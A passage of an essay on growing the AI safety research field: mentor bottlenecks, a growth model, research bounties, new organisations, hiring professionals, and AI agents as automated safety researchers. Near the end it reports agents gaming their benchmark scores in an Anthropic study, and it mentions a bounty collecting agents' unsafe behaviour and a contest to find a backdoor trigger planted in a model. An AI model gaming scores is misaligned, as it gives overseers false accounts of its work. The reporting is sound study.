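| Six fellows per mentor | 15% | 5 years |
| Six fellows per mentor, but only 2.5% become mentors | 7% | 10 years |
| Fellows become mentors after one year | 9% | 8 years |
| 10% of mentors leave each year | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Outside seniors equal to 10% of mentors join each year | 15% | 5 years |

Doubling the number of fellows per mentor doubles the growth rate, but the gain disappears if the extra load halves each fellow's chance of becoming a mentor. Recruiting ten experienced outsiders a year for every 100 mentors has about the same effect as doubling each mentor's load, without that risk. Growth falls by half if twice as many mentors leave.

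These are long-run growth rates, so they don't predict the next few years. Fellowships have expanded quickly, and a large group of recent fellows could become mentors around 2029.

The model can also show what share of fellows would have to become mentors to sustain a given growth rate. McAleese roughly estimated that technical staff grow by 21% a year. For the number of mentors to grow that fast, with each mentor taking three fellows, 15% of fellows would have to become mentors. Growth of 40% a year would require 41%. Even if every fellow became a mentor after three years, the number of mentors would grow by only 64% a year, so it could not double annually.

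Growth therefore depends heavily on *q*, which no fellowship seems to publish. The closest figure is a forecast by MATS's Winter 2023–24 mentors that 16% of their fellows could found a research organisation. If all of those fellows became mentors, that would be enough for growth of about 22% a year. But the forecast is probably optimistic, and some people who could lead research will prefer doing their own research to mentoring.

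The delay *L* has little effect on the growth rate when growth is slow, but it matters a lot when the field has a deadline. A fellow who starts in January 2027 and takes three years to become a mentor could begin mentoring in 2030, and her own fellows could do so in 2033. If advanced AI is about five years off, the field has time for one new generation of mentors and perhaps the start of a second. Some people become mentors sooner, such as those who mentor at SPAR straight after MATS.

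University science shows what can go wrong with *q*. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* (Roy, Velasco and Edwards, 2024) divides the number of new engineering PhDs each year by the number of professors, then multiplies by a career length of 20 years. From 2006 to 2021, the average professor trained 8.1 PhDs over a career, so if the number of professorships stays constant, only about one graduate in eight can become a professor. In the model with *g* set to 1, each professor trains about 0.4 PhDs each year, 5% of professors leave, and 12% of graduates replace them.

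In engineering, the number of posts largely determines how many graduates become professors. The simulation in *Late retirement, early careers, and the aging of U.S. science and engineering professors* (Ghaffarzadegan and Xu, 2018) includes the same limit, with universities hiring to replace people who leave or to fill new posts. AI safety is less constrained because its organisations are growing and can promote people faster. But if fellowships grow faster than senior posts, *q* will fall however good the fellows are.

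### Are mentors really what runs out?

The model assumes that mentors can fill all their places and that someone will fund those places. MATS's growth is some evidence against the idea that mentors are the main limit. Between Winter 2023–24 and Summer 2026, its number of mentors grew by about 80% a year. Former fellows could not have become mentors quickly enough to account for most of that increase, so MATS must have recruited many senior researchers who were already in or near the field.

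More potential mentors seem to be available. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd says that applications to mentor at MATS are growing 2.2-fold a year, compared with 1.8-fold for applications to be a fellow. For Winter 2024–25, would-be mentors asked for nearly three times as many fellows as MATS expected to admit, so the number of places limited MATS more than the number of willing mentors did. But willing mentors are not always good ones, and the increase in applications may consist mostly of people whom MATS's advisers would turn down.

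According to *Industrializing a small field*, Boyd Kane argues that fellowships reject over 95% of qualified applicants because mentor capacity doesn't scale. That figure is hard to support because nobody knows how many applicants are qualified. In MATS's Summer 2026 round, 84% of the applicants who reached the mentors got no offer. Whether this shows a shortage of mentors depends on how many of those applicants the mentors would have accepted with unlimited time.

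*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. If mentors were the only limit, those places would fill. Selectors most likely think too few applicants are good enough. But their standard may depend on how much time mentors have, since a busy mentor may prefer an empty place to a fellow who needs a lot of help.

The shortage of mentors looks more serious after the fellowship. A fellow takes 20 to 30 hours of a mentor's time over ten weeks, and then the commitment ends. A junior employee who needs two hours a week takes about 90 hours in a working year and still needs mentoring the next year. A senior researcher may therefore be willing to accept three fellows in a summer but not to hire any of them. If that is common, it would explain how the number of fellows can grow so much faster than the number of research jobs.

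### Handing part of the job to research managers

Some of a mentor's work doesn't require great research ability. According to *What I like about MATS and research management*, a MATS mentor and fellow meet for 30 minutes a week by default and discuss only the research, while a research manager handles the rest. In MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)*, a mentor for founders offers more time, with one to two hours of individual meetings a week, which he describes as standard.

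If a manager's help let a mentor spend half an hour a week on each fellow instead of two hours, with no loss of quality, the mentor could take four times as many fellows in the same time. In the model, going from three fellows per mentor to 12 raises growth from 7% to 25%. But MATS's mentors have reported saving less than half the time one more fellow needs. Even if mentors spent all the saved time on extra fellows, growth would reach only 8 or 9%.

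*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists research managers among the scarcest senior people in research, but says a good one need not be a great researcher. This suggests a larger pool to recruit from, including people who have managed research in other fields. It is unclear whether employers would accept a research manager's reference in place of a mentor's. A manager who has worked with 30 fellows can compare each one with many others, but may be less able than a mentor to judge the research.

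### Larger groups and students' later careers

Nobody has tested whether AI safety fellows do worse when their mentor has more fellows, so the best evidence comes from universities. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022) linked records of who trained whom to publication records for 309,654 scientists in chemistry, physics and neuroscience. It measured the size of a trainee's group as the number of people the same mentor trained within five years before or after the trainee's graduation, and compared the largest quarter of groups with the smallest.

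Their main outcome, "survival", means that a trainee goes on to train at least one person within 25 years, which is close to the model's *q*. In the 1990s, survival was 30 to 40% lower among trainees from large groups. The version in *Nature Human Behaviour* covers more scientists and puts the gap at 38 to 48% for those who graduated between the 1980s and 1995, according to Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers*.

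That drop is large, but it doesn't cancel out a doubling of the load. If *k* doubles and *q* falls by 30 to 48%, the number of mentors still grows by 7.5 to 10.5% a year, compared with 7% before and 15% if *q* had held steady. The drop caused by a doubling may be smaller, because the largest quarter of groups are probably more than twice the size of the smallest quarter. Heavier loads may well produce more mentors in total, even though each trainee has a worse chance of becoming one.

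Trainees who survived a large group tended to do better than survivors from small ones, with more citations and more trainees of their own. In chemistry and physics, people from large groups were more likely to train more than about five others, even though they were less likely to train anyone at all. Strong trainees may thrive in a large group because they need less attention, or because the group gives them better contacts and equipment.

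In the University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025), Roberta Sinatra, who co-wrote the study, suggests that trainees in large groups may be less likely to survive in academia because they compete for their mentor's time. Two results support her. In large groups, survivors had written more papers with their mentor during training than dropouts had, while in small groups there was no clear difference. Trainees of mentors who published a lot were also less likely to survive. These results do not prove that lack of attention lowers survival. Xing and colleagues matched trainees on such things as early publications, but they could not observe ambition or ability. A mentor may also choose to write papers with the trainees who already look most likely to succeed.

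Mathematicians show a more complicated pattern. *The role of mentorship on protégé performance* (Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral, 2010) studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. It compared the number of students each one trained with the number expected from artificial family trees, in which the links between mentors and students were shuffled. Students whose mentors trained fewer than three people in their careers went on to train 37% more students than expected. When mentors trained ten or more, students from the first third of the mentor's career trained 29% more than expected, and those from the last third trained 31% fewer.

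Prolific mentors may have given each student less time as they got older, or students who wanted to train others may have chosen rising mentors while less ambitious students went to famous mentors late in their careers. Malmgren and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. They also counted students over a whole career, whereas people running a fellowship need to know how many students a mentor can handle at once. Their result is better evidence that the most experienced mentor is not always the best than for any particular limit on how many students a mentor should take.

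Research output may level off too as a group grows. The Scientist's *Lab Size Study Stirs Debate* reports that in a study of biology labs, the number of papers rose steadily with lab size, but the benefit of more members topped out at 10 to 15 once the researchers accounted for citations and journal prestige. One microbiologist doubted that this was the ideal size. Labs this large also usually have postdocs who help the students, while most fellowship streams have none. CORDIS's *How important is teamwork for academic success* describes a separate study, led by the University of Kansas, which found that academic career prospects are worse in disciplines with larger teams. However, disciplines differ in so many other ways that this is weak evidence about mentors' attention.

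All of these studies concern PhD students and postdocs, who spend years with one supervisor. A fellow spends about three months with a mentor, so a bad match does less damage, and the fellow may find another mentor afterwards. Most of this research also counts leaving academia as dropping out, even for someone who gets an excellent research job in industry. Many of the best jobs in AI safety are in companies, so the university figures probably overstate how much being in a large group would harm fellows. There is very little randomised evidence on mentoring. The University of Wisconsin–Madison cites a review of 109 studies of attempts to improve mentoring between 2002 and 2022, of which only six (5.5%) were randomised trials.

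### What the mentor gives up

A mentor with three fellows spends 60 to 90 hours on them over ten weeks. The fellows each work 40 hours a week, or 1,200 hours in total. Counting only the research produced, mentoring is therefore worth the mentor's time if an hour of a fellow's work is worth more than 5 to 7.5% of an hour of the mentor's. Adding 30 hours for selection raises the threshold to 7.5 to 10%. Most fellows probably exceed it, since mentors choose them carefully.

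The calculation doesn't account for meetings breaking up the long stretches of concentration that difficult research needs, or for the useful work fellows might have done without this mentor. It also treats research hours as interchangeable. If a mentor is one of three people in the world who could develop a new approach to alignment, no number of hours from people running experiments will replace hers. This is a reason to let a few senior people do only research, while those whose agendas produce plenty of well-defined experiments take on more fellows.

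Timing also matters. In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, Frederick Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He based this mainly on experience, which included managing the development of an operating system at IBM. Experienced staff have to stop and train the newcomers, and managers have to divide up the work again. More people also need to talk to one another, and the number of possible pairs rises from 45 with ten people to 190 with 20. Brooks admitted that his law was a gross oversimplification.

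Brooks's point about the time lost to training applies directly to mentoring. A mentor who has to finish testing a model before its release in two months would be unwise to take on three fellows now. His point about communication applies less, because fellows in a programme mostly work on separate projects and have little need to coordinate. It matters more inside a growing organisation, where people share code and depend on each other's results. Brooks was also writing about a single project with a fixed end, whereas nobody knows the deadline for AI safety. The longer the field expects to have, the more time it can spend on training. If it had only a year, most senior researchers should probably stop mentoring anyone who needs more than a few weeks to become useful.

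### Teaching research taste or finding it

Teichman's interviewees regarded research taste as perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to cultivate, and expected AI to make it more valuable. A mentor without taste can teach someone to run experiments but can't reliably tell them which ones to run. So *q* depends partly on whether fellows acquire taste or programmes merely find people who already have it.

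Some research on elite scientists suggests that mentors pass on more than technical knowledge. Xing and colleagues describe earlier work which found that students of successful mentors were unusually likely to do prize-winning research, and that those who moved away from their mentor's topics after graduating were the most likely to join the elite. A student who succeeds on a new topic has presumably learned how to choose one. But famous mentors get the first pick of students, so selection could explain much of this pattern.

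The effect of assigning more fellows to each mentor depends on whether mentors teach taste or mostly identify it. If a mentor teaches taste through long conversations, halving the time per fellow should reduce the number who acquire it. If taste is mostly something people bring with them, a mentor needs only enough time to notice it, and it makes sense to try out more people. MATS's records give some support to the second approach, because application data do not reliably distinguish between the strongest candidates, so the next person on the list may be nearly as likely to turn out well as the last person admitted.

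The truth is probably a mixture. Field-builders would learn much more from following fellows for several years, and comparing those who got more mentor time with similar fellows who got less, than from MATS fellows' ratings of their own progress.

### Other explanations for slow growth

Some organisations would hire another researcher immediately if they had money for the salary, so funding is what limits them. One sceptic of larger training programmes thought this was true of the whole field, and that graduates who found no paid post would lose their skills or leave. MATS's interviews can't rule this out, because Teichman spoke mostly to people at organisations that were already hiring, and teams that never got a first grant had no hiring manager to interview.

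The field's few dozen grantmakers are also short of time, which can hold up grants even when money is plentiful. This constraint is starting to ease. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that Longview Philanthropy grew from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and that Coefficient Giving tripled its technical AI safety team. However, if funding grows much faster than the number of senior researchers, organisations may spend a lot of it hiring them away from one another.

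Other organisations would spend the salary on a manager if they could find one. Kairos and Constellation think generalists are the scarcest people, though they did not say that generalists matter more than researchers. They want candidates who already know AI safety well, and few applicants do. One reader, who works in operations at a think tank, replied that a good manager can learn a new field in two or three weeks. One of the article's authors answered that newcomers often take months to understand the field's priorities and sometimes never do. If the reader is right, employers could ease much of the shortage by dropping the requirement. They might test this by hiring a few experienced outsiders.

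The shortage of mentors is partly due to a shortage of managers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that a good head of operations may allow an organisation to hire several more researchers, and that researchers sometimes end up running organisations out of duty because nobody else will. A senior researcher who spends ten hours a week on budgets, visas and recruitment could supervise two more juniors if a manager took over half of that work. This would save her far more time than research managers have saved MATS's mentors. It is also a reason to doubt estimates of mentor capacity that assume senior researchers will keep dividing their time as they do now.

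Teichman heard from a few large organisations that had the capacity to supervise more people, but whose internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring. Neither a grant nor more mentors would change that, because the decision belongs to executives who weigh safety staff against other priorities. Fellowships may help a little, since a fellow who is not an employee may not count towards the limit. The company could then use its spare supervisors, although the fellow would still need a job elsewhere afterwards.

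## Bounties, new organisations and experienced recruits

If senior researchers have no time for more newcomers, perhaps some newcomers could do useful research without a supervisor. In late 2025, shortly before he became a MATS fellow, Boyd Kane proposed that researchers post questions on a public website. Companies or charities would put bounties on the questions, and anyone could claim a bounty by answering.

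### Kane's research bounties

Kane compares programmes by how many people they can take each year (throughput) and how much they reveal about each person's ability to do safety research (signal). MATS takes few people, but doing well there tells an employer a lot, whereas an online course can take thousands, but finishing one is weak evidence that someone can do research. Kane thinks bounties could fill the gap between the two. Any number of people may try, and anyone who answers a question that Anthropic has paid for has shown Anthropic something it cares about. Some software projects already pay outsiders for well-defined pieces of work and use the results to decide whom to hire.

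A bounty would also do part of a mentor's job by helping researchers choose questions. Kane had avoided some questions because he feared they were dead ends for reasons he couldn't see. If Ines saw a $10,000 bounty from Anthropic, she could be fairly confident that someone experienced thought the question was worth several months of work. But she would get no comments on her plan, and nobody would warn her in week two that her approach was failing. Bounties are therefore better suited to people who can already do research than to those who are still learning.

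Someone must then decide whether an answer deserves the money. The researcher who asked the question is the obvious judge, but Kane worried that poor submissions would swamp that person. His alternative is a prediction market, where people bet on whether a paper answering the question will reach a certain number of citations. The funder bets that it won't, and shortly before publishing, the people who wrote the paper bet that it will.

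Suppose a "yes" contract costs 20 cents and pays $1 if such a paper has 20 citations within a year. A funder spends $10,000 on 12,500 "no" contracts at 80 cents each. Ines buys the 12,500 matching "yes" contracts for $2,500. If her paper gets 20 citations, she collects $12,500, and her profit of $10,000 is the bounty. If it doesn't, she loses the $2,500 as well as the months she spent on the paper.

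This arrangement spares the judge, but Ines needs money to place the bet. Anyone who hears about her paper early could buy the contracts first and collect a bounty for research they didn't do. Friends could cite one another's papers to reach the threshold. One reader pointed out that citations favour people with academic contacts, and that a year is a long time to wait for feedback. Kane wasn't very convinced by the market either, and proposed it mainly because he thought checking answers was a big problem.

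### The replies to Kane

Neel Nanda expected an hour of his time spent mentoring at MATS to produce more research than an hour spent posting and judging bounties. Checking an answer takes a long time, and questions that are both important and precise enough for a bounty are hard to write. If a careful reading takes three hours, the 20 to 30 hours that a mentor spends on one fellow would cover only seven to ten submissions, most of which might be wrong. Kane accepted that bounties could add to researchers' work, though they would spare programme staff from arranging visas and housing.

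OscarD (2026), in *AI safety prizes*, argues that prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner and anyone can easily check the answer. Hardware that verifies what a data centre is doing with its chips could meet both conditions, as could some interpretability problems. For example, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 contest to find the hidden trigger they had planted in a model. OscarD doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment in enough detail for a technical prize, and thinks policy work is a poor fit because judging it is subjective. Prizes also give competitors a reason to keep early results to themselves, so several teams may repeat the same failed experiment.

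People without savings can't easily compete for bounties, because they have to pay for rent and computing power before they can win. A reader of Kane's post who wanted to do alignment research said they could work for nine months on a grant of £40,000 a year with a probable £20,000 bounty at the end, but not unpaid for a probable £60,000, because another researcher might answer first. MATS pays a Winter 2027 fellow $19,200 for 12 weeks, whatever the result. Someone with a one in five chance of winning a bounty would need a prize of $96,000 to expect the same pay for that work. Funders could pay entrants a salary and add a smaller prize, but a grantmaker would then have to choose the entrants, which is the kind of selection Kane wanted to avoid.

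### What safety bounties have produced

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies misbehaviour in AI systems, ran a bounty shortly before Kane made his proposal. For five weeks in August and September 2025, it collected reproducible cases of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that people submitted 295 cases. Palisade awarded nine of them prizes of $250 to $1,000, totalling $3,750.

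Palisade automated the first part of the judging. An AI agent attempted each task in an isolated environment, and a language model checked the logs for misaligned behaviour. People then analysed all the examples. According to the report, four of its writers evaluated submissions and three other people helped, so the judges' time may well have cost more than the prizes. These submissions were fairly easy to check because Palisade could run each one and see what the agent did, whereas a paper on an open research question would usually take longer to judge.

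The bounty was also a way to find people. *Expression of Interest, AI Misalignment Bounty*, Palisade's advance notice, said the best entrants might be offered contract work. In a reply to OscarD, another supporter of prizes recalled that the publication ChinaTalk had hired the winner of an essay competition as an editor. He also thought that large sums mattered less than organisers tend to assume, and that organisers should put more effort into finding entrants and giving them fast feedback.

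The Alignment Research Center (ARC) came closer to Kane's idea in 2026 with the contest in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Developers can look for dangerous behaviour by running a model many times, but they may miss behaviour that is rare, and a capable model may recognise the test. ARC wants to use a network's weights to predict what it will do. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, gives entrants the weights of a random network and a limit on computation. Their program must estimate the network's average activations (the numbers its artificial neurons produce) more accurately than it could by running the network as many times as the limit allows.

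A computer scores the entries, so teams could submit up to 50 a day without anyone having to read them, according to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) puts the total prize money at more than $150,000.

Even here, the score doesn't measure everything ARC wants, because a carefully tuned program can score well even if it reveals little about neural networks. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC therefore sets aside $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the method it thinks has most improved its understanding. Its staff award these prizes based on entrants' technical write-ups, so at least about a fifth of the money still depends on people's judgement.

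One entrant in the first phase published a record of 69 failed approaches, with the measurements that ruled them out. This could save other researchers time. The second phase closed on 19 September 2026, so it is too early to say whether the contest has advanced ARC's research.

Bounties can also go to people already in the field. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes two earlier puzzles, for each of which Nanda had offered an extra $500. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn, both already safety researchers, solved them and asked for the money to go to a charity. For one puzzle, they explained how the model worked but did not find the function the puzzle asked for. They argued that nobody could practically recover it from the model, and the organiser had to decide whether their answer counted as a solution.

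OpenAI also pays outsiders who find ways to abuse its products or make them unsafe, through a Safety Bug Bounty it launched in March (OpenAI, 2026). This work is useful, but finding a flaw in a product differs from answering an open research question.

With bounties, programmes do not have to choose participants in advance, and mentors do not have to meet them every week. But senior researchers have to write the questions and judge the answers, and entrants take on most of the financial risk. Bounties probably work best for problems that a computer can mostly score, which are only a small part of the field.

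### The case for more organisations

Someone who wins a bounty will usually still want a job. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argues that the field needs more people to start organisations, including training programmes, but discourages founders by giving researchers more status and often more pay. He also thinks the people most worried about AI tend to be cautious and theoretical, unlike the typical founder. He wants podcasts to interview more founders, career advisers to recommend founding as a path, and funders to ask specifically for proposals for new organisations.

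Kidd says the number of working researchers grows by about 25% a year. Applications to mentor at MATS are growing faster, at 1.5-fold a year according to one copy of his essay and 2.2-fold according to another. At 25% a year, the field would be about six times as large after eight years. Kidd considers making it 10 to 100 times as large in that time, which would require growth of 33 to 78% a year. He co-founded a field-building organisation and acknowledges the conflict of interest.

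Hobbhahn had made a similar case in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), soon after he started Apollo Research. His main argument was that existing organisations were hiring too slowly to absorb the capable people they rejected. He guessed that there were twice as many capable people as places if he counted those who could contribute within a month of starting a job, and 20 times as many if he counted those who could do so within about six months with decent mentoring. Most of the possible gap therefore consists of people who would need a mentor.

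Hobbhahn thought many fairly junior people could already mentor, because they had managed staff in other industries or had good research ideas. He also thought large AI companies employed many capable mentors who supervised few newcomers, because the companies weren't hiring fast enough. More organisations would give both groups somewhere to mentor. A new group wouldn't need an original agenda at first and could spend its first year repeating or extending published work.

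He suggested that funders offer groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year, or at most $1.5 million per group. If a group failed, its members would have gained experience and could join another organisation. He thought little would be lost, because many of them would otherwise do no safety work at all. This argument is less convincing for a senior founder, who could have spent the year on research or mentoring.

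One reader of Hobbhahn's essay used to think it was more efficient to expand existing organisations, which already have managers and offices. After talking to people at several of them, the reader concluded that growing is harder than it looks, because large organisations are harder to manage and slower to change direction. This is a stronger argument for new organisations than the number of rejected applicants.

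### Who would lead them

A new organisation still needs someone to choose the research and judge the results. Suppose a senior researcher who supervises four people leaves to start an organisation and hires four others. The field gains supervision only if a colleague can take over her old team. She will also have to raise money, recruit and find an office, so she may have less time for research. The field gains more when the founder has not been mentoring, or when she has a partner who can run the organisation.

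Employing 500 more people a year through new organisations would require many founders. The 67 active technical organisations in McAleese's count average nine full-time staff. At that size, founders would have to start about 55 organisations every year, each with at least one person who could lead research. Some might grow much larger, but they would then need managers and more senior researchers.

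The founder of one proposed volunteer laboratory hoped to avoid the limit by accepting hundreds of unpaid contributors and being much less selective about people than about research topics. The laboratory still needed people who knew which research was worth doing, and its announcement listed advisers, screening and interviewing applicants, and money as the most pressing bottlenecks.

New organisations also take up grantmakers' time. Ajeya Cotra replied to Hobbhahn that she was the only person at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) who worked mainly on technical safety grants, and that she did not have time to assess all the plausible proposals. New organisations, especially those with young founders, tended to run into complications that academic grants did not, so Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for them than for someone who wanted money to retrain. Its technical team has grown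 since, but a funder still has to assess a founder's research judgement and ability to run an organisation.

The critic from the November 2025 debate also wanted more organisations, but only from founders with a good strategic understanding of AI risk. He thought founders should develop this understanding by writing publicly or by spending substantial time under a mentor who had it. Otherwise, he expected many young founders to end up selling AI companies practice environments for training models. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted AI safety. The critic replied that selling these environments had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such start-ups would appear within a year or two.

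Kidd's count suggests that such companies were rare in 2025, but the critic's point about founders is harder to dismiss. New organisations ease the shortage of jobs but increase demand for senior researchers, managers and grantmakers. The case for them is strongest when the founder is experienced and was not already supervising many people.

### Recruiting experienced professionals

Experienced managers could fill some of those posts. In the growth model above, recruiting senior outsiders equal in number to 10% of mentors each year had about the same effect as doubling each mentor's load. But those outsiders would have to be able to mentor researchers, and many experienced applicants come from management, policy or law.

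A study published in 2026 drew on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying, or had tried, to enter AI safety, and with seven people who were either talent specialists or leaders of organisations. These 25 interviews followed an earlier round. The professionals it describes had 15 years' experience on average, in fields such as technology, government, healthcare and communications. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to make the move.

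The interviewers found most of the 18 through responses to their first article, which was also about problems in AI safety recruitment, so people with a bad experience had more reason to reply. They did not separate those who had found a job from those still looking. The study included only seven people on the employers' side, so it can show how hiring goes wrong in particular cases, but not how often.

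One organisation received 670 applications for a single post in special projects. Estimates of how long employers spend on each candidate ranged from 30 seconds for a CV to about five minutes, so 670 applications would take between six and 56 hours, before any interviews. Some hiring teams complained of CVs so closely tailored to the advertisement that they could not be genuine, and one recruiter met applicants who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. But another hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people in a round who looked ready to advance immediately.

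A senior professional applying to manage a small team went through eight stages over eight months. The stages included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. The applicant said the hiring process for a more senior job in another industry would have been less demanding. If advanced AI is five years away, eight months is 13% of the time left.

Organisations sometimes left posts empty for months, and some said they preferred this to hiring the wrong person. This may be sensible for a research post, where a weak recruit takes up a scarce supervisor's time. It makes less sense for a post that would free up supervisors' time. A reader with experience of hiring in finance and professional services thought that leaving posts open was the bigger risk, and that other industries accepted occasional bad hires as a normal part of business.

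Three organisations had difficulty judging credentials from outside AI safety, and nine candidates did not know what employers were looking for. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that actually tested applicants' familiarity with the community, such as which events they had attended and whether they knew its vocabulary. Someone with more than 20 years in public health commented that several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. She replied that her colleagues constantly had to make decisions about new problems with too little information.

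Employers have some reason for caution. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations records did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously suitable background did very well. That is evidence against choosing people by their CVs, wherever they come from. An employer would learn more from a short, paid trial of the actual work than from a famous former employer or a list of AI safety events. But somebody has to design and mark the trial, and the interviewers heard of one test that measured different skills from those central to the job description.

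One interviewee suggested learning from the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former programme of the US federal government. Graduates in any subject took a single national test of their ability to write, analyse a problem and work with others. Those who passed could apply to any federal agency and then had two paid years to find out whether the work suited them. A shared assessment could save AI safety employers from testing the same person repeatedly. It would be harder to set up than the federal one because dozens of separate organisations would have to agree on what to test and trust the result.

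Seven of the experienced professionals eventually felt they couldn't keep investing in the move, and five had focused on their own projects. Some registered companies or started consultancies. They may have the management experience that many young founders lack, but they still have to find people who can direct research.

An experienced manager could take administrative work off senior researchers, but others must first spend time selecting the manager and explaining the field's priorities. Hiring more managers would not by itself produce more research mentors. For that, the field would need to recruit senior scientists from elsewhere, either one at a time or in whole academic groups, as wartime physics projects did.

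## Using AI agents in place of more researchers

Recruiting senior scientists takes time, so a funder in a hurry could instead pay for AI agents, language models that write code, run experiments and act on the results with little human help. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, an April 2026 essay by a member of Apollo Research writing in a personal capacity, proposes this. The essay assumes that advanced AI may be only a few years away, in which case funders should keep paying for salaries and new organisations but could not expand fast enough that way.

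### What $100 million would buy

The proposal has a funder pay in three steps, each much larger than the last:

| Grant | Agents and computing | Salaries and other costs | Share for salaries and other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million, for a year | $3 million | $2 million | 40% |
| $14 million | $10 million | $4 million | 29% |
| $108 million | $100 million | $8 million | 7% |

At $130,000 to $200,000 per MATS fellow, including the extension, the last grant would pay for roughly 540 to 830 fellows.

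Before the first grant, the funder and the team would agree on a graph of some measure of safety against money spent. The measure might be the number of different, seriously misaligned "features" that agents find inside models, counting only those that a human expert confirms are serious. If the line kept rising as the team spent more, the funder would quickly pay for the next step. The team would have to publish enough for others to use the method.

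A team could find ways to raise the count without making any model safer. The essay concedes that this is "definitely a possibility" and says that a programme should probably stop if all its measures fail in this way. But someone has to notice the failure, ideally before the programme has received several grants. One reader doubted the example itself, because even a well-behaved model needs internal features to recognise terrible behaviour, so finding them might reveal little.

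According to the essay, agents are most promising for monitoring and control, where one set of agents can attack, another can defend, and both get a score. Apollo is building a monitoring product, so it has an interest in this claim. The essay describes agents as much less promising for conceptual research, where current models seem to produce any answer rather than a good one.

### Research that a benchmark can score

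Anthropic has tried something similar on a much smaller budget. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models:

- sycophancy, or giving way to a user's mistaken beliefs
- deception
- hallucination
- concealing uncertainty
- social bias
- privacy violations
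- power seeking
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure instead of doing what the user wants
- complying with jailbreaks
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is processing

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, wrote up a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, got a score and tried again. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

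(result − starting score) ÷ (perfect score − starting score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

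The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic. They also beat the untrained model on benchmarks the agents had never seen and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in API fees, while each researcher received $150 an hour. Excluding GPUs, five agents running for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, and one researcher working the full eight hours would cost $1,200.

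Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison because the researchers, unlike the agents, could not test an idea, see its score and revise it. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of 150 noisy scores usually overstates performance a little. The size of the gap also depends on which researchers the agents are compared with. Anthropic's chart for deception shows 85% for the agents and 20% for humans, but the 20% is the average of six researchers. Anthropic says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal somewhere between 60 and 70%. Chen and colleagues see the results as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

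Thirty runs in which the agents started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which they chose their own direction. However, all the agents had read the same published research, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used a single published technique. The agents could therefore do without a new idea from a researcher, but this doesn't show that they could have managed without the published research.

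An earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had different results. Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. Giving each agent a different starting direction helped a great deal, perhaps because these agents ran on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. For about $18,000, the agents closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning known methods and closed 23%. But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

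The agents also sometimes gamed their scores, a concern raised in the $100 million proposal. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but a model that tried harder to hide its cheating might have had one reported.

This applies only to failures that someone already knows how to measure. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later version's narrower title describes the result better.

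### Research without a score

Agents do much worse when nobody can score the answer automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table have shifted away from what a model was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 in API credit, and access to GPUs. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

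The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the agent software. Even so, the graders rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six.

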